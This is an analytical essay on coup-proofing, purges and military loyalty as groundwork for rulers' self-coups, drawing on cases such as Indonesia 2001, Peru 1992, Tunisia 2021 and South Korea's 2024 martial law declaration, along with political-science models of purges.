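# Coup-proofing and the loyalty of security forces as groundwork for a seizure of power

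## What coup-proofing is and why rulers need armed people

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting ruler. Coup-proofing refers to measures that make it harder for the armed forces to do this. Rulers have had good reason to take such measures. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a widely cited study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, reports that there were fifty-five attempted coups in the Arab states alone between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and that half of them succeeded.

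A ruler who wants to shut a parliament, annul an election or stay past a legal term has to prevent a coup and also get armed people to carry out orders. Somebody must surround the building, turn the members away and arrest those who will not leave, and the rest of the army and police must at least let it happen. Quinlivan observes that a regime has to fear its military's active opposition but can live with its passivity, whereas the security services can bring a regime down simply by failing to do their work. An army that stays in barracks after being ordered to close a parliament does not threaten the ruler's survival, but it is disobeying the order.

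Political scientists have mostly studied this as the guardianship dilemma, in which armed forces strong enough to protect the state are also strong enough to threaten it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this logic is flawed. Disloyal officers would have to overthrow the government and also defeat the enemy it was facing, so a stronger external threat can make them more loyal. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can also be disloyal by standing by while an uprising or a rebellion brings the ruler down. He argues that a competent army has little motive to save the ruler, because it often survives a change of regime intact, unless a radical movement threatens everyone at the top. Paine is writing about rulers under attack. A ruler who orders the army to close a parliament is the attacker, and the officers' own position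 may be in no danger. They would then lack the one motive Paine finds for a competent army to stay loyal.

Indonesia in 2001 shows that an army can refrain from a coup without obeying the president. Abdurrahman Wahid became president in October 1999, some seventeen months after the fall of the long-ruling general Soeharto, with a party that held about a tenth of the seats in parliament. International Crisis Group's *Indonesia's Presidential Crisis* (2001) credited him with reducing the military's political role drastically, and faster than most people had expected. When parliament began proceedings to dismiss him, the army did not try to take power. WSWS (2001), a partisan socialist news site, reported that a general who commanded the army's strategic reserve told a parade of some 800 elite troops in May 2001 that the army would mount no coup against the president.

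The same army would not help him against the legislature. On 5 May Wahid suggested declaring an emergency and disbanding parliament. According to an International Crisis Group briefing published later that month, the army chief of staff, Endriartono Sutarto, then told the press that he had advised the president not even to consider it. In July Wahid tried to replace the commander of the armed forces, but the officers he approached reportedly turned him down (WSWS). In the early hours of 23 July he issued his decree anyway. The security forces ignored it, and within hours the legislature replaced him with his deputy, as Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness* (2001) reported that week.

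Wahid's case is an imperfect example because he had not split his army into rival camps to prevent a coup. The army had largely withdrawn from politics, but it was not entirely passive. More than a thousand troops with dozens of tanks massed opposite the palace on the day before the decree, and Human Rights Watch (2001) judged that the army was regaining much of the political influence it had lost in 1998. Still, its officers left Wahid in office for months and refused throughout to close parliament for him. An army too divided to stage a coup would leave a ruler in much the same position, because officers' failure to agree on removing him does not mean they have agreed to break the law for him. International Crisis Group contrasts Wahid's decree with President Sukarno's of 1959, which had the full support of the military. Sukarno's decree abolished Indonesia's parliamentary constitution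 and seems to have been Wahid's model.

Wahid was attempting a self-coup, in which a sitting ruler illegally tries to disable another branch of government, expand power or stay in office. His order dissolving both houses was the decisive step, the act by which a ruler openly breaks the remaining limits on power. The people who were supposed to enforce the order refused. Refusal here includes open disobedience, delay and half-hearted execution. Because a self-coup breaks the law at an identifiable moment, its enforcers can see that the order is illegal and refuse. A ruler who gathers power gradually, through lawful amendments, statutes and appointments, may become equally dominant without ever giving them such an order.

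A purge is the removal of officers or officials because the ruler doubts their loyalty. A parallel force is an armed body outside the regular military's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarized police. Counterbalancing is the use of such forces to check the regular military. Groundwork means coup-proofing and related measures that a ruler takes before a decisive step, whether or not the ruler was already planning that step. For example, a president who purges the officer corps after a scare may not be planning to act against parliament.

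Writers disagree about what counts as coup-proofing. Quinlivan limits the term to what a regime does to prevent a military coup. *Keeping the Soldiers at Bay*, an article on Turkey, applies it to a wide variety of measures, including economic and social ones. A wider definition counts more rulers as having coup-proofed.

### Quinlivan's five policies

Quinlivan starts from Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook on carrying out a coup. In Luttwak's description, a small group infiltrates a critical part of the state apparatus and uses it to cut the government off from the rest, and everyone else then quickly accepts the new rulers. The plotter therefore needs a few key posts, some troops near the capital, secrecy and speed. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote, as was Saddam Hussein, president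 of Iraq since 1979. Quinlivan attributes the change largely to policies that deny plotters what Luttwak's method requires.

All three regimes relied on special loyalties of family, tribe or sect. A committed minority can staff the security services of a whole country, but it cannot easily fill a field army. Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had served, the regime would have had about 13.7 security men per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, while controlling a place in open conflict, such as Ulster, can take 20. The lower ranks of a single army division, however, would use up every man aged 20 to 39 in a community of more than 70,000.

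The regimes kept the posts that matter in a coup for people they trusted and applied looser standards everywhere else. Saddam used Baath Party files, which recorded each member's tribal ties, to put associates in key positions and move men he doubted to marginal ones. Under this system, the officers a plotter most needs are also the most dangerous for him to approach.

Parallel militaries slow coup plotters down. According to Quinlivan, such a force must be able to engage, and perhaps defeat, disloyal units close to the regime's vital points, though it need not match the regular army in size or be able to beat it in a civil war. It should have the same kind of weapons as the army, believe itself a match for army units, and report to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry. The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder in a revolt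 of 1929. It has key garrisons between the capital and the regular army, much of which is based in military cities near the frontiers. Anyone marching on Riyadh would have to fight on the way, which would give everybody else time to choose a side. Powell (2017) lists several studies that find such arrangements can lower the likelihood of coups.

They also create new potential rivals to the ruler. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, a parallel force of four brigades. Asad came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him and brought other elite units into the city. The two sides faced each other for about a month in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. The system made a quick seizure of power impossible, as intended, but the suspected usurper was one of its own commanders.

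Having several internal security agencies, with overlapping duties and separate lines to the ruler, makes it harder to plot in secret. A plotter who wins over one agency still has to evade the others, and he cannot be sure that a colleague he sounds out does not report to one of them. Iraq's rulers learned the value of having more than one agency in June 1973, when the Baath Party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organization and little political support, because no other agency was watching him. The number of agencies grew afterwards, and by the late 1990s one of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of every formation.

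Quinlivan argues that the fostering of expertness belongs on this list because training makes officers worse plotters. A well-trained officer knows how much force an operation takes, and he will plan for the worst case, in which he has to defeat the parallel military rather than slip past it. He therefore has to recruit more units, and every additional unit requires more conversations that somebody may report. If, to use invented numbers, each approach to a fellow officer carried an independent 5 percent risk of exposure, ten approaches would carry a risk of about 40 percent and thirty a risk of nearly 80. His professional habit of detailed planning adds to the risk. The regimes wanted this technical skill without the solidarity that usually accompanies it, so they sent officers to staff college while trying to break down their sense of themselves as a corporate body.

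Money pays for other coup-proofing measures and also gives a plotter's potential recruits more to lose. Saudi Arabia passes subsidies to loyal tribes through the National Guard. Syria, which had less oil money, let its security officials profit from smuggling and used import licences as rewards. A plotter has to ask people to risk livelihoods they owe to the ruler, and can offer only promises in return.

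Purges prepared the way for the five policies in Iraq, though they are not one of the five. After the 1968 coup, the Baathists removed suspect men from the army and quickly made party members regular officers to replace them. Risa Brooks describes how Saddam later continued to purge and rotate officers regularly, leaving few in place long enough to organize anything.

Coup-proofing reduced military strength. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt put them in the brigades that led the crossing of the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two favoured divisions, and sent its initial assault force in with older equipment.

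### From survival to obedience

The five policies affect obedience differently. Expertness and mutual surveillance discourage an officer from attempting a coup, because he judges that it would fail or that someone would inform on him. But neither gives him a reason to act for the ruler, and an officer who is good at weighing risks may wonder what will happen to him if he follows an illegal order and the ruler then falls. Kinship and privilege do give him a reason, because they tie his fortunes to the ruler's. Shared guilt has the same effect. Quinlivan notes that Iraqi security men who had taken part in the regime's abuses could not simply change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured one prison, none of its 300 defenders survived.

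Iraq in 1991 is his best evidence that forces built against coups can also be made to fight. After the defeat in Kuwait, parts of the regular army joined a revolt around Basra, and the Kurds rose in the north. Baghdad stayed quiet, with at least two Republican Guard brigades in the city and the police and security units still at their posts, and loyal troops crushed the revolts elsewhere. But the loyal forces were defending themselves as well as Saddam. Rebels had attacked surrendered security men and officials' families, which may have driven people who were wavering back to the regime. Soldiers ordered to lock out a parliament have no such fear. Coup-proofing also doesn't always produce armies that fight for the ruler. In the Arab uprisings of 2011, some armies fired on crowds, some held back and some split. Bou Nassif's *Endgames* traces the officers' conduct partly to the legacies of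 earlier coup-proofing.

Quinlivan treats the survival of three regimes as the essential demonstration that coup-proofing works, but this evidence is limited because he does not compare them with regimes that did the same things and fell. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer while the risk to rulers over their long tenures stayed high. On that reading, coup-proofing gives a ruler time, which may be enough for one who plans a decisive step. Quinlivan's rulers, though, had no independent parliament left to close, so his article describes how rulers keep power they already have.

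Whether loyal force matters as much for seizing power is a separate question, with three possible answers. It may be necessary, in which case rulers who lack it should fail practically every time. It may only help, in which case some unprepared rulers will succeed, and the success rates of self-coups should differ between rulers who laid groundwork and those who did not. Or observers may infer loyalty from the outcome, calling the army loyal because the ruler won and disloyal because he lost. Ruling out this last possibility takes evidence of the soldiers' attitude from before the outcome. Such evidence exists for Indonesia, where newspapers reported Sutarto's advice to Wahid about ten weeks before the decree.

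## Do takeovers by rulers depend on loyal forces?

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) compare self-coups around the world in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* and conclude that military backing separates those that succeed from those that fail. They reason that a president has no legal authority to close a congress, so he cannot expect the congress or the courts to comply. The congress can impeach him and the courts can rule against him, but neither response has any effect if the army keeps him in power.

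They started from the University of Illinois Cline Center's list of 943 coups and self-coups between 1949 and 2019. After setting aside cases that looked more like ordinary coups, they kept 31 self-coups. Their table of cases by type of regime, however, adds up to 33, of which 25 succeeded. The table runs to 2021, two years past the original list, so the two extra cases may be El Salvador in 2020 and the United States in 2021. Self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts under dictatorships, 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, and both attempts in parliamentary democracies.

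### The nine cases

For their closer comparison, Pion-Berlin and colleagues exclude autocracies whose congresses or courts were rubber stamps, which leaves nine cases under at least minimally democratic rule.

| Case | What the ruler tried to do | Armed forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan 1958 | Dissolve the National Assembly and avoid losing an election | Backed him | Success |
| Uruguay 1973 | Dissolve a congress that opposed his plans | Backed him | Success |
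| Peru 1992 | Dissolve the congress and the courts | Backed him | Success |
| Guatemala 1993 | Act against the congress to avoid impeachment | Refused | President resigned |
| Indonesia 2001 | Dissolve parliament to avoid impeachment | Refused | President lost office |
| Ecuador 2005 | Dismiss the Supreme Court | Withdrew support | President lost office, justices stayed |
| The Gambia 2016 | Overturn an election he had lost | Refused, backed his opponent | President stepped down after West African states intervened |
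| El Salvador 2020 | Force lawmakers to approve a loan | Backed him | President backed down |
| United States 2021 | Overturn an election he had lost | Refused | President backed down |

The case-by-case list has three clear successes, but the table by regime type gives four for the same nine cases, so the success rate is either 33 or 44 percent. On the list, three of the four rulers with military backing succeeded, and none of the five without it did.

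Chance could produce some of this pattern. If backing made no difference, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the nine cases. Of the 84 possible sets of three, only four come entirely from the four cases with backing, a probability of about 5 percent. That is suggestive, but it depends on how Pion-Berlin and colleagues classified each army.

Ecuador is hard to classify. President Gutiérrez tried to retire the whole Supreme Court in March 2005, and a few weeks later the congress voted to depose him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that the military withdrew its support and escorted him from the palace when he refused to leave, but also that it declined to back his state of emergency. The army may have abandoned him only after he had lost. If Ecuador counts as a case with backing, the 5 percent becomes about 12. The Gambia is also less clear than it appears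 in the table, because Yahya Jammeh gave way to foreign troops as well as to his own army's refusal.

El Salvador is the one case in which a ruler had the army's support and still failed. President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police and gave lawmakers a week to approve a loan for his security plan. He threatened to provoke a popular insurrection and dissolve the assembly if they did not. A few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. He never ordered the troops to carry it out, so it is unknown whether they would have obeyed.

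Pion-Berlin and colleagues include the United States based on their own argument that the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was a self-coup attempt by President Donald Trump. They reason that he summoned and urged on supporters who meant to stop Congress from certifying his defeat. The Cline Center classifies an event with that date in its identifier as both a self-coup and a coup by dissidents.

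Even on their reading, "refused" is an odd description of what the American military did, because nobody had ordered soldiers to keep Congress from meeting. They write that Trump came closest to a direct order when he told the acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, had been signalling for months that he would keep the armed forces out of politics, and the National Guard eventually helped clear the building. But we cannot tell from this case what soldiers would have done if they had been ordered to stop Congress from meeting.

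### Why the success rates differ

In Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts.

This figure differs from Pion-Berlin and colleagues' one in three mostly because the two studies count different things. More than four in five of 46 cases means at least 37 successes and at most nine failures. Pion-Berlin and colleagues have six failures, if El Salvador is one of them, so the two lists contain similar numbers of failures but very different numbers of successes. Chin and Wright include any illegal action that an incumbent takes or sponsors against other people in the regime to stay in office longer or gain power. About 40 percent of their cases involve undermining an election or keeping its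 winner out of office, and only a quarter involve an emergency declaration. Attacks on opposition parties and their leaders are much more common.

Many of these actions probably need cooperative police, judges or election officials rather than troops. A success rate above 80 percent is therefore weak evidence of how readily soldiers obey an order to close a parliament. Chin and Wright also list an attempt by Trump, but the conduct they cite is his pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the election result.

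Totals vary with the definition used. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts 83 attempts by leaders to extend their time in office by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77 percent) succeeded. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with his own research and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He reports large discrepancies among his sources.

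### Lima in 1992 and Seoul in 2024

Alberto Fujimori's party had only a handful of seats in Peru's congress, which resisted his demand for extraordinary powers to fight terrorism. In 1992 he dissolved congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. The army surrounded the congress building with tanks and kept lawmakers out. A more compliant congress later replaced the one he had dissolved. The paper by Pion-Berlin and colleagues shows that the army supported him, but not how he had won that support.

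South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced a similar problem but was much less successful. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had impeached officials and cut his budget. On the night of 3 December 2024, he declared martial law in a televised speech, citing "anti-state forces". He had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, and several later testified that he told them of the decision without inviting discussion (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The Assembly could vote martial law down, so Yoon needed soldiers and police to stop its members from meeting.

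Yoon had sympathetic people in some of the most important posts. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, had gone to the same high school as Yoon and had run his security service before moving to the ministry that September. Yeo In-hyung, who led the military's counterintelligence command, had also gone to the school. The courts later found that both men had done far more than pass on orders. The judges who convicted Yoon said that Kim had encouraged Yoon's "irrational decision", according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026).

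Yeo had met the president and the minister several times to discuss how to carry out the plan. His notes covered arresting 14 prominent people, where to detain them and seizing the election commission's servers. Choi (2026), in a Korean-language court report for iNews24, adds that on the day before the declaration Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defence Command, wrote a memo about sealing off the Assembly with a counter-terrorism unit. The group of planners was small, however. Park An-su, the army chief of staff, became martial law commander only on the day of the declaration, and the court found too little evidence that he had joined in the planning.

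The senior commanders mostly did as Yoon wanted. Special forces flew to the Assembly by helicopter. The commander of one elite unit led troops who broke the building's windows and cut its power, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). Park issued a decree banning all political activity and asked the national police chief to block access. The police then turned everyone away, including lawmakers. According to CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*, prosecutors say Yoon called Lee that night and told him troops could shoot if they had to. They say he also called Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command, and urged him to get inside quickly because too few members had arrived to lift martial law. The court found that Yoon had also told Lee to send men into the chamber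 to carry members out one by one, and that Lee had passed the order down.

Regan, Seo and Bae (2026) recount in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* that citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances against the soldiers on live television. Lawmakers forced their way in, and nobody carried any members out. All 190 present voted to end martial law, including 18 of the 108 lawmakers from Yoon's own party. He gave way within six hours of declaring it.

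The judges who sentenced five of the commanders in September 2026 considered why there had been so little violence. Lee had told his troops to go unarmed, and Park had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. But Choi reports that the court gave Lee only limited credit. It found that direct force was absent at the scene because field commanders and soldiers carried out their duties passively and because citizens resisted.

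The instruction to go unarmed and the ban on tasers are evidence of half-hearted refusal. Both date from the night itself, so this evidence doesn't depend on knowing who won. It is harder to establish what the soldiers were thinking, because by the time of the trials everyone involved had reason to stress their reluctance. The crowd also makes it hard to isolate loyalty as the cause, since soldiers who might have moved through an empty corridor had to decide whether to hurt people on live television.

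Yoon's top commanders obeyed him, but the units at the building did much less than he asked, so his case can count as either military support or refusal. If it counts as support, South Korea is a second case, after El Salvador, of a ruler who had the army behind him and lost. Chin and Wright instead stress Yoon's political isolation. They say that overt military support of the kind he initially had is helpful but not always decisive, and that rulers very rarely attempt a self-coup without first getting their own party's leaders behind them.

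Yoon's appointments gave him commanders who would issue orders to their troops, but not several hundred people willing to drag elected politicians out of a room. In Lima, tanks kept lawmakers out of the building, so no soldier had to remove them.

The courts punished officials who obeyed Yoon as well as Yoon himself. The Constitutional Court removed him by 8 votes to 0 in April 2025, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, calling the dispatch of troops to the Assembly the core of the case. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years and the national police chief 12, according to Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. The five commanders received between 9 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military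 commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

Yoon has appealed his life sentence. He says he declared martial law to warn the opposition and that this was not an insurrection. The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty. The verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

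One of Yoon's convictions became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence. It did so partly because, as Koo reports, he had mobilized the presidential security forces in January 2025, weeks after his impeachment, to stop investigators from detaining him. His guards were willing to act for him after he had lost his powers, although soldiers had held back the month before. But protecting the president is a bodyguard's job, so their actions do not show that they would have cleared the Assembly.

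### Armies that obey out of deference

A ruler may not need much groundwork if the army is used to obeying civilians. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, argues that powerful, politicized militaries tend to stage coups of their own, whereas weaker and apolitical ones tend to assist a president's self-coup. He reasons that a neglected army is easy to win over because even a small gain is large by its standards. He adds that such an army has usually accepted the principle that soldiers obey elected civilians, and may see refusing an order as meddling in politics.

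Grewal's main case is Tunisia, where President Kais Saied froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister in July 2021, then rewrote the constitution to expand his powers. The army obeyed his order to shut parliament. Before that, Saied had appointed a military doctor as health minister, put the army in charge of much of the response to covid-19 and promoted the top officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held. Grewal writes that a single ministry was a major win for armed forces that had long been on the margins. One general later defended the army's conduct, telling Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena".

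Saied's gifts to the army count as groundwork, but they required little of him. Grewal does not describe a purge or a new armed force. If Grewal is right, other rulers may spend years remaking their armies because of the kind of army they inherited, and a ruler who inherits a deferential army could seize power much sooner.

The same principle can also lead officers to refuse. Milley told Trump that he could never allow the politicization of the uniform, in an exchange quoted by Pion-Berlin and colleagues. After 6 January, the American service chiefs reminded their troops in writing that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law. The Tunisian general thought that refusing would be political, and Milley thought the same about going along, so a norm of staying out of politics does not settle which an officer should do.

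Whether an army obeys a ruler's order may depend on how lawful the order looks. Grewal says that foreign governments should teach armies how to respond to "quasi-legal but undemocratic orders", and he notes that the US State Department kept certifying Tunisia's military as apolitical and professional after the military had shut the parliament. On this view, a ruler facing a deferential army might gain more from a plausible legal argument than from a purge.

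Grewal cites Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil as countries where the army refused to support a ruler's takeover, and all three armies had a history of involvement in politics. He writes that American pressure also influenced Brazil's generals, and reportedly settled their decision not to help President Jair Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022. South Korea only partly fits his argument. After decades of democratic rule, its senior commanders followed the president's orders, as he would expect, but the units below them were less deferential.

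### What soldiers expect of one another

Naunihal Singh, whose 2014 book *Seizing Power* draws heavily on coups in Ghana, argues that a coup's outcome depends on what soldiers within the army expect one another to do. Most want to avoid fighting each other, so they try to join the side they expect the others to join. Plotters can win by capturing the radio station and announcing that they have already won, because units that believe them stop resisting.

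Singh was writing about coups against rulers, but the same logic should apply when the ruler gives the order. The ruler starts with an advantage because he already controls the chain of command and can go on television whenever he likes, but he can lose that advantage quickly. Yoon announced martial law on television, and within hours television was showing soldiers who had failed to get past civilians. Any officer watching could infer that other units were not trying hard to carry out their orders.

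A calculation with invented numbers shows why even a moderate change in loyalty could matter a great deal. Suppose a ruler gives orders to ten units and needs at least seven to obey, and each unit decides independently. If each has a 50 percent chance of obeying, the chance that at least seven do is 17 percent. If each has a 65 percent chance, it is slightly better than even, and if each has an 80 percent chance, it is 88 percent. On these assumptions, a ruler would not need to make every unit fully reliable. He could purge and promote until each was fairly likely to obey, and the combined odds would rise much faster than the loyalty of any one unit.

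The assumption of independence leaves out what Singh considers important. If the units instead watch one another so closely that all ten always do the same thing, the ruler's chance of success equals the chance that any single unit obeys, which is 50 percent in the first case and 80 in the second. This helps a ruler with doubtful troops, whose chance rises from 17 percent to 50, and slightly hurts one with mostly loyal troops. An unprepared ruler may therefore do well if he can convince everyone at the start that the matter is settled, while a well-prepared one can still fail if one visible refusal persuades the rest to hold back.

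Units also differ in importance. The one at the parliament's entrance may matter more than the other nine together. A unit that turns up but does almost nothing is hard to classify in a calculation that counts each unit as either obeying or disobeying.

### From military backing to groundwork

The cases fit the view that a ruler needs armed supporters, at least when he tries to close an institution by force. They are much weaker evidence that he has to prepare them in advance. Pion-Berlin and colleagues record whether the army supported the ruler, but they do not compare what rulers had done beforehand to secure that support. In Uruguay, the president was fighting Marxist insurgents, and he replaced the congress with a military council of state. An army that shares the ruler's enemies and receives a share of his power may support him without first being purged.

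The ruler's political weakness could also explain the refusals and the failures. Of the five rulers whose armies did not back them, Jammeh and Trump had lost elections, Abdurrahman Wahid was already facing impeachment in Indonesia, and Jorge Serrano feared impeachment in Guatemala. In Pion-Berlin and colleagues' account, none of the four rulers with backing was as close to losing office. Officers have little reason to take a legal risk for a president who will probably be gone in a few weeks. If that is why they refused, a more loyal officer corps might have refused as well.

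Rulers also choose when to act. Chin and Wright assume that a leader who attempts a self-coup thinks he has a good chance, and Zhu's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes a similar argument about ordinary coups. Rulers who doubt their troops will mostly not try, so the data omit the failures they would have suffered. If soldiers refuse early enough, there may be no attempt to count. For example, Grewal treats Brazil in 2022 as a self-coup attempt that failed when the military refused, while the Cline Center first listed an attempted coup there that December and later reclassified it as a conspiracy. A high success rate among the rulers who went ahead is therefore compatible with loyal forces being close to indispensable, but also with rulers drawing their confidence from something else, such as a large popular majority.

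The most serious gap is that the totals and success rates above cover only attempted takeovers, which leaves out rulers who purged their armies but never attempted one. Many rulers purge, so looking back from a list of takeovers will turn up many purges. If eight in ten rulers of a certain kind purged their officers at some point, finding a purge before eight in ten of their takeovers would not show that the two are linked. A proper test would follow rulers who purged and similar rulers who did not, then compare the share of each group that later attempted a takeover.

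Zhu comes closer to answering this question because he also asks which regimes are prone to attempts. He finds that leaders are significantly more likely to try to extend their terms unconstitutionally in presidential democracies and in personalist regimes, where power is concentrated in one person. Personalist rulers by definition have more control over appointments and security forces, so we would expect this result if such groundwork made takeovers easier. But they usually also have weak parties and compliant courts, and any of these could explain the finding.

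Even a clear link between purges and takeovers would not show that purges make takeovers possible, because a failed coup can lead to both. Timoneda and colleagues argue that failed coups give dictators an opening to concentrate power quickly. A ruler who survives one, as Venezuela's president did in 2002 and Turkey's did in 2016, has an obvious reason to purge and may also face opponents too discredited to resist a takeover. The purge would then come before the takeover without having made it possible. This evidence leaves open whether purges make later takeovers more likely.

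## Purging officers and promoting loyal ones

A ruler who wants dependable officers has to work out which ones he distrusts, remove them before they can act together, replace them, and make the consequences of disloyalty clear to everyone who remains. Any of these steps can provoke the coup he is trying to prevent. Most dictators who fall by unconstitutional means fall to their own associates. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) reproduces a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik, in which coups removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

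### How a purge proceeds

Officers who dislike a ruler have good reason to hide it, so he has to identify suspects from indirect signs, and may use informers, party files or software that scores officers. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) counts a removal as political if the officer was popular enough to look like a rival, opposed the ruler's policies, or had plotted or come under suspicion of plotting. An officer removed for his popularity may have done nothing disloyal. In Syria, Hafez al-Asad removed high-ranking officers because they were loyal to his brother Rifaat.

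Dismissal gives an officer a strong reason to act at once, while his subordinates still obey him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf. Even with Musharraf abroad, officers refused to take orders from his replacement, Ziauddin Butt, and within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif and Butt. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. Guinea-Bissau's President Vieira dismissed his chief of staff in 1998 and set off a rebellion.

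Butt had the title of army chief, but no officers would obey him. Sudduth assumes that a purge takes full effect only once the new appointees have gained control of their units and begun to watch the people in them. Until then, a ruler can reduce the danger by sending a rival to a post where he commands no troops. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) describes how Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who took power in Iraq in the 1968 coup, later sent one of his fellow plotters, General Ammash, abroad as an ambassador.

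Rulers often make a purge public because they want the remaining officers to see it. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected and had them executed in front of their colleagues. North Korea's Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing high-ranking officers may also deter unrest outside the army, because it shows opponents that the regime can identify and remove powerful people it does not want.

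A purge can also frighten officers into striking first, since those who see a colleague removed may conclude that they are next. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that purges were associated with a higher risk of coups in authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2004. They reason that purges shrink the ruler's base of support. But a ruler whose associates are already turning against him is likely to purge more and to face more coups, so existing disloyalty may explain part of the link.

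### Small moves and moments of weakness

Svolik's 2009 model explains how a ruler might gain power over people who could overthrow him. The ruler shares power with a group of allies and can try to take some of their share. If he succeeds, he starts the next round stronger relative to them. Their only real defence is the threat of a coup. But a coup is risky, and the allies see only imperfect signs of what he is doing, so they may let a real power grab pass. After enough successful grabs, they are too weak to threaten him.

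Invented numbers show why small moves help. Suppose that officers would lose 4 units, through risk and disruption, by staging a coup. An open grab that would take 10 units from them gives them a reason to rebel. Five steps that take 2 units each do not, if the officers judge each step separately, although the total loss is the same. But officers who foresaw the whole series would have as much reason to rebel at the first step as at a single large grab. The argument therefore depends on their being unsure whether a given transfer is routine or a given retirement is really about age.

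Sudduth objects that other insiders can usually see a purge happening. As she reads Svolik's model, a ruler whose actions everyone could see would never purge, yet many rulers purge openly. She explains open purges with a model in which the officers' strength varies for reasons unrelated to the purge.

Let p1 be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and p2 the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the officers alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p2/(1 + c). The officers tolerate the purge as long as this reduced chance is at least as good as their present one, which means that

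c ≤ p2/p1 − 1.

If a coup has a 20 percent chance of succeeding now and would have a 50 percent chance next year, the largest purge officers will tolerate is one of size 1.5, which lowers next year's chance to 0.5/2.5, or 20 percent. This leaves the officers no worse off than they are today but stops them from recovering. The ruler will purge up to this limit if he loses no more than π(p2 − p1) by doing so, where π is the value of winning power in a coup. If a coup is more likely to succeed now than later, he cannot safely purge. The model therefore implies that rulers purge when the danger is temporarily low, not when they most need protection.

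Both sides in the model know all the probabilities, so no purge in it ever provokes a coup. Obote, Sharif and Vieira presumably misjudged how many officers would side with the man each was trying to remove. A ruler who gets p1 wrong may be overthrown, and the officers who know the true figure have a reason to hide it from him.

To test the model, Sudduth looked for moments when officers were likely to be weak. One such moment comes just after a successful coup, which has shown how many armed people support the new ruler. Anyone who dislikes him will doubt that others would join a second attempt. Over time, this information goes out of date and officers regain their ability to coordinate. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a 1969 coup and then dismissed three of the officers behind it. One of them, Major el Atta, launched another coup, but forces loyal to Nimeiry and officers who had refused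 to join defeated it.

Her data covered 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and political purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 yearly observations. She reports strong support for the prediction that rulers who take power by coup purge most at the start of their tenure, and for the more general prediction that purges become more likely as the chance of a successful coup falls. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the test relies on indirect measures.

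*Purging Militaries*, which introduces an enlarged version of Sudduth's dataset, records 1,007 purges and covers 566 leaders in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005. The average yearly probability of a purge in an autocracy was 18 percent in Latin America and 24 to 26 percent in every other region. These rates are higher than in Sudduth's original data partly because the new dataset includes officers removed for any reason. It records the apparent reason separately, so users can exclude officers who lost their jobs for incompetence or crime, but this works only if the coders judged the motive correctly from news reports.

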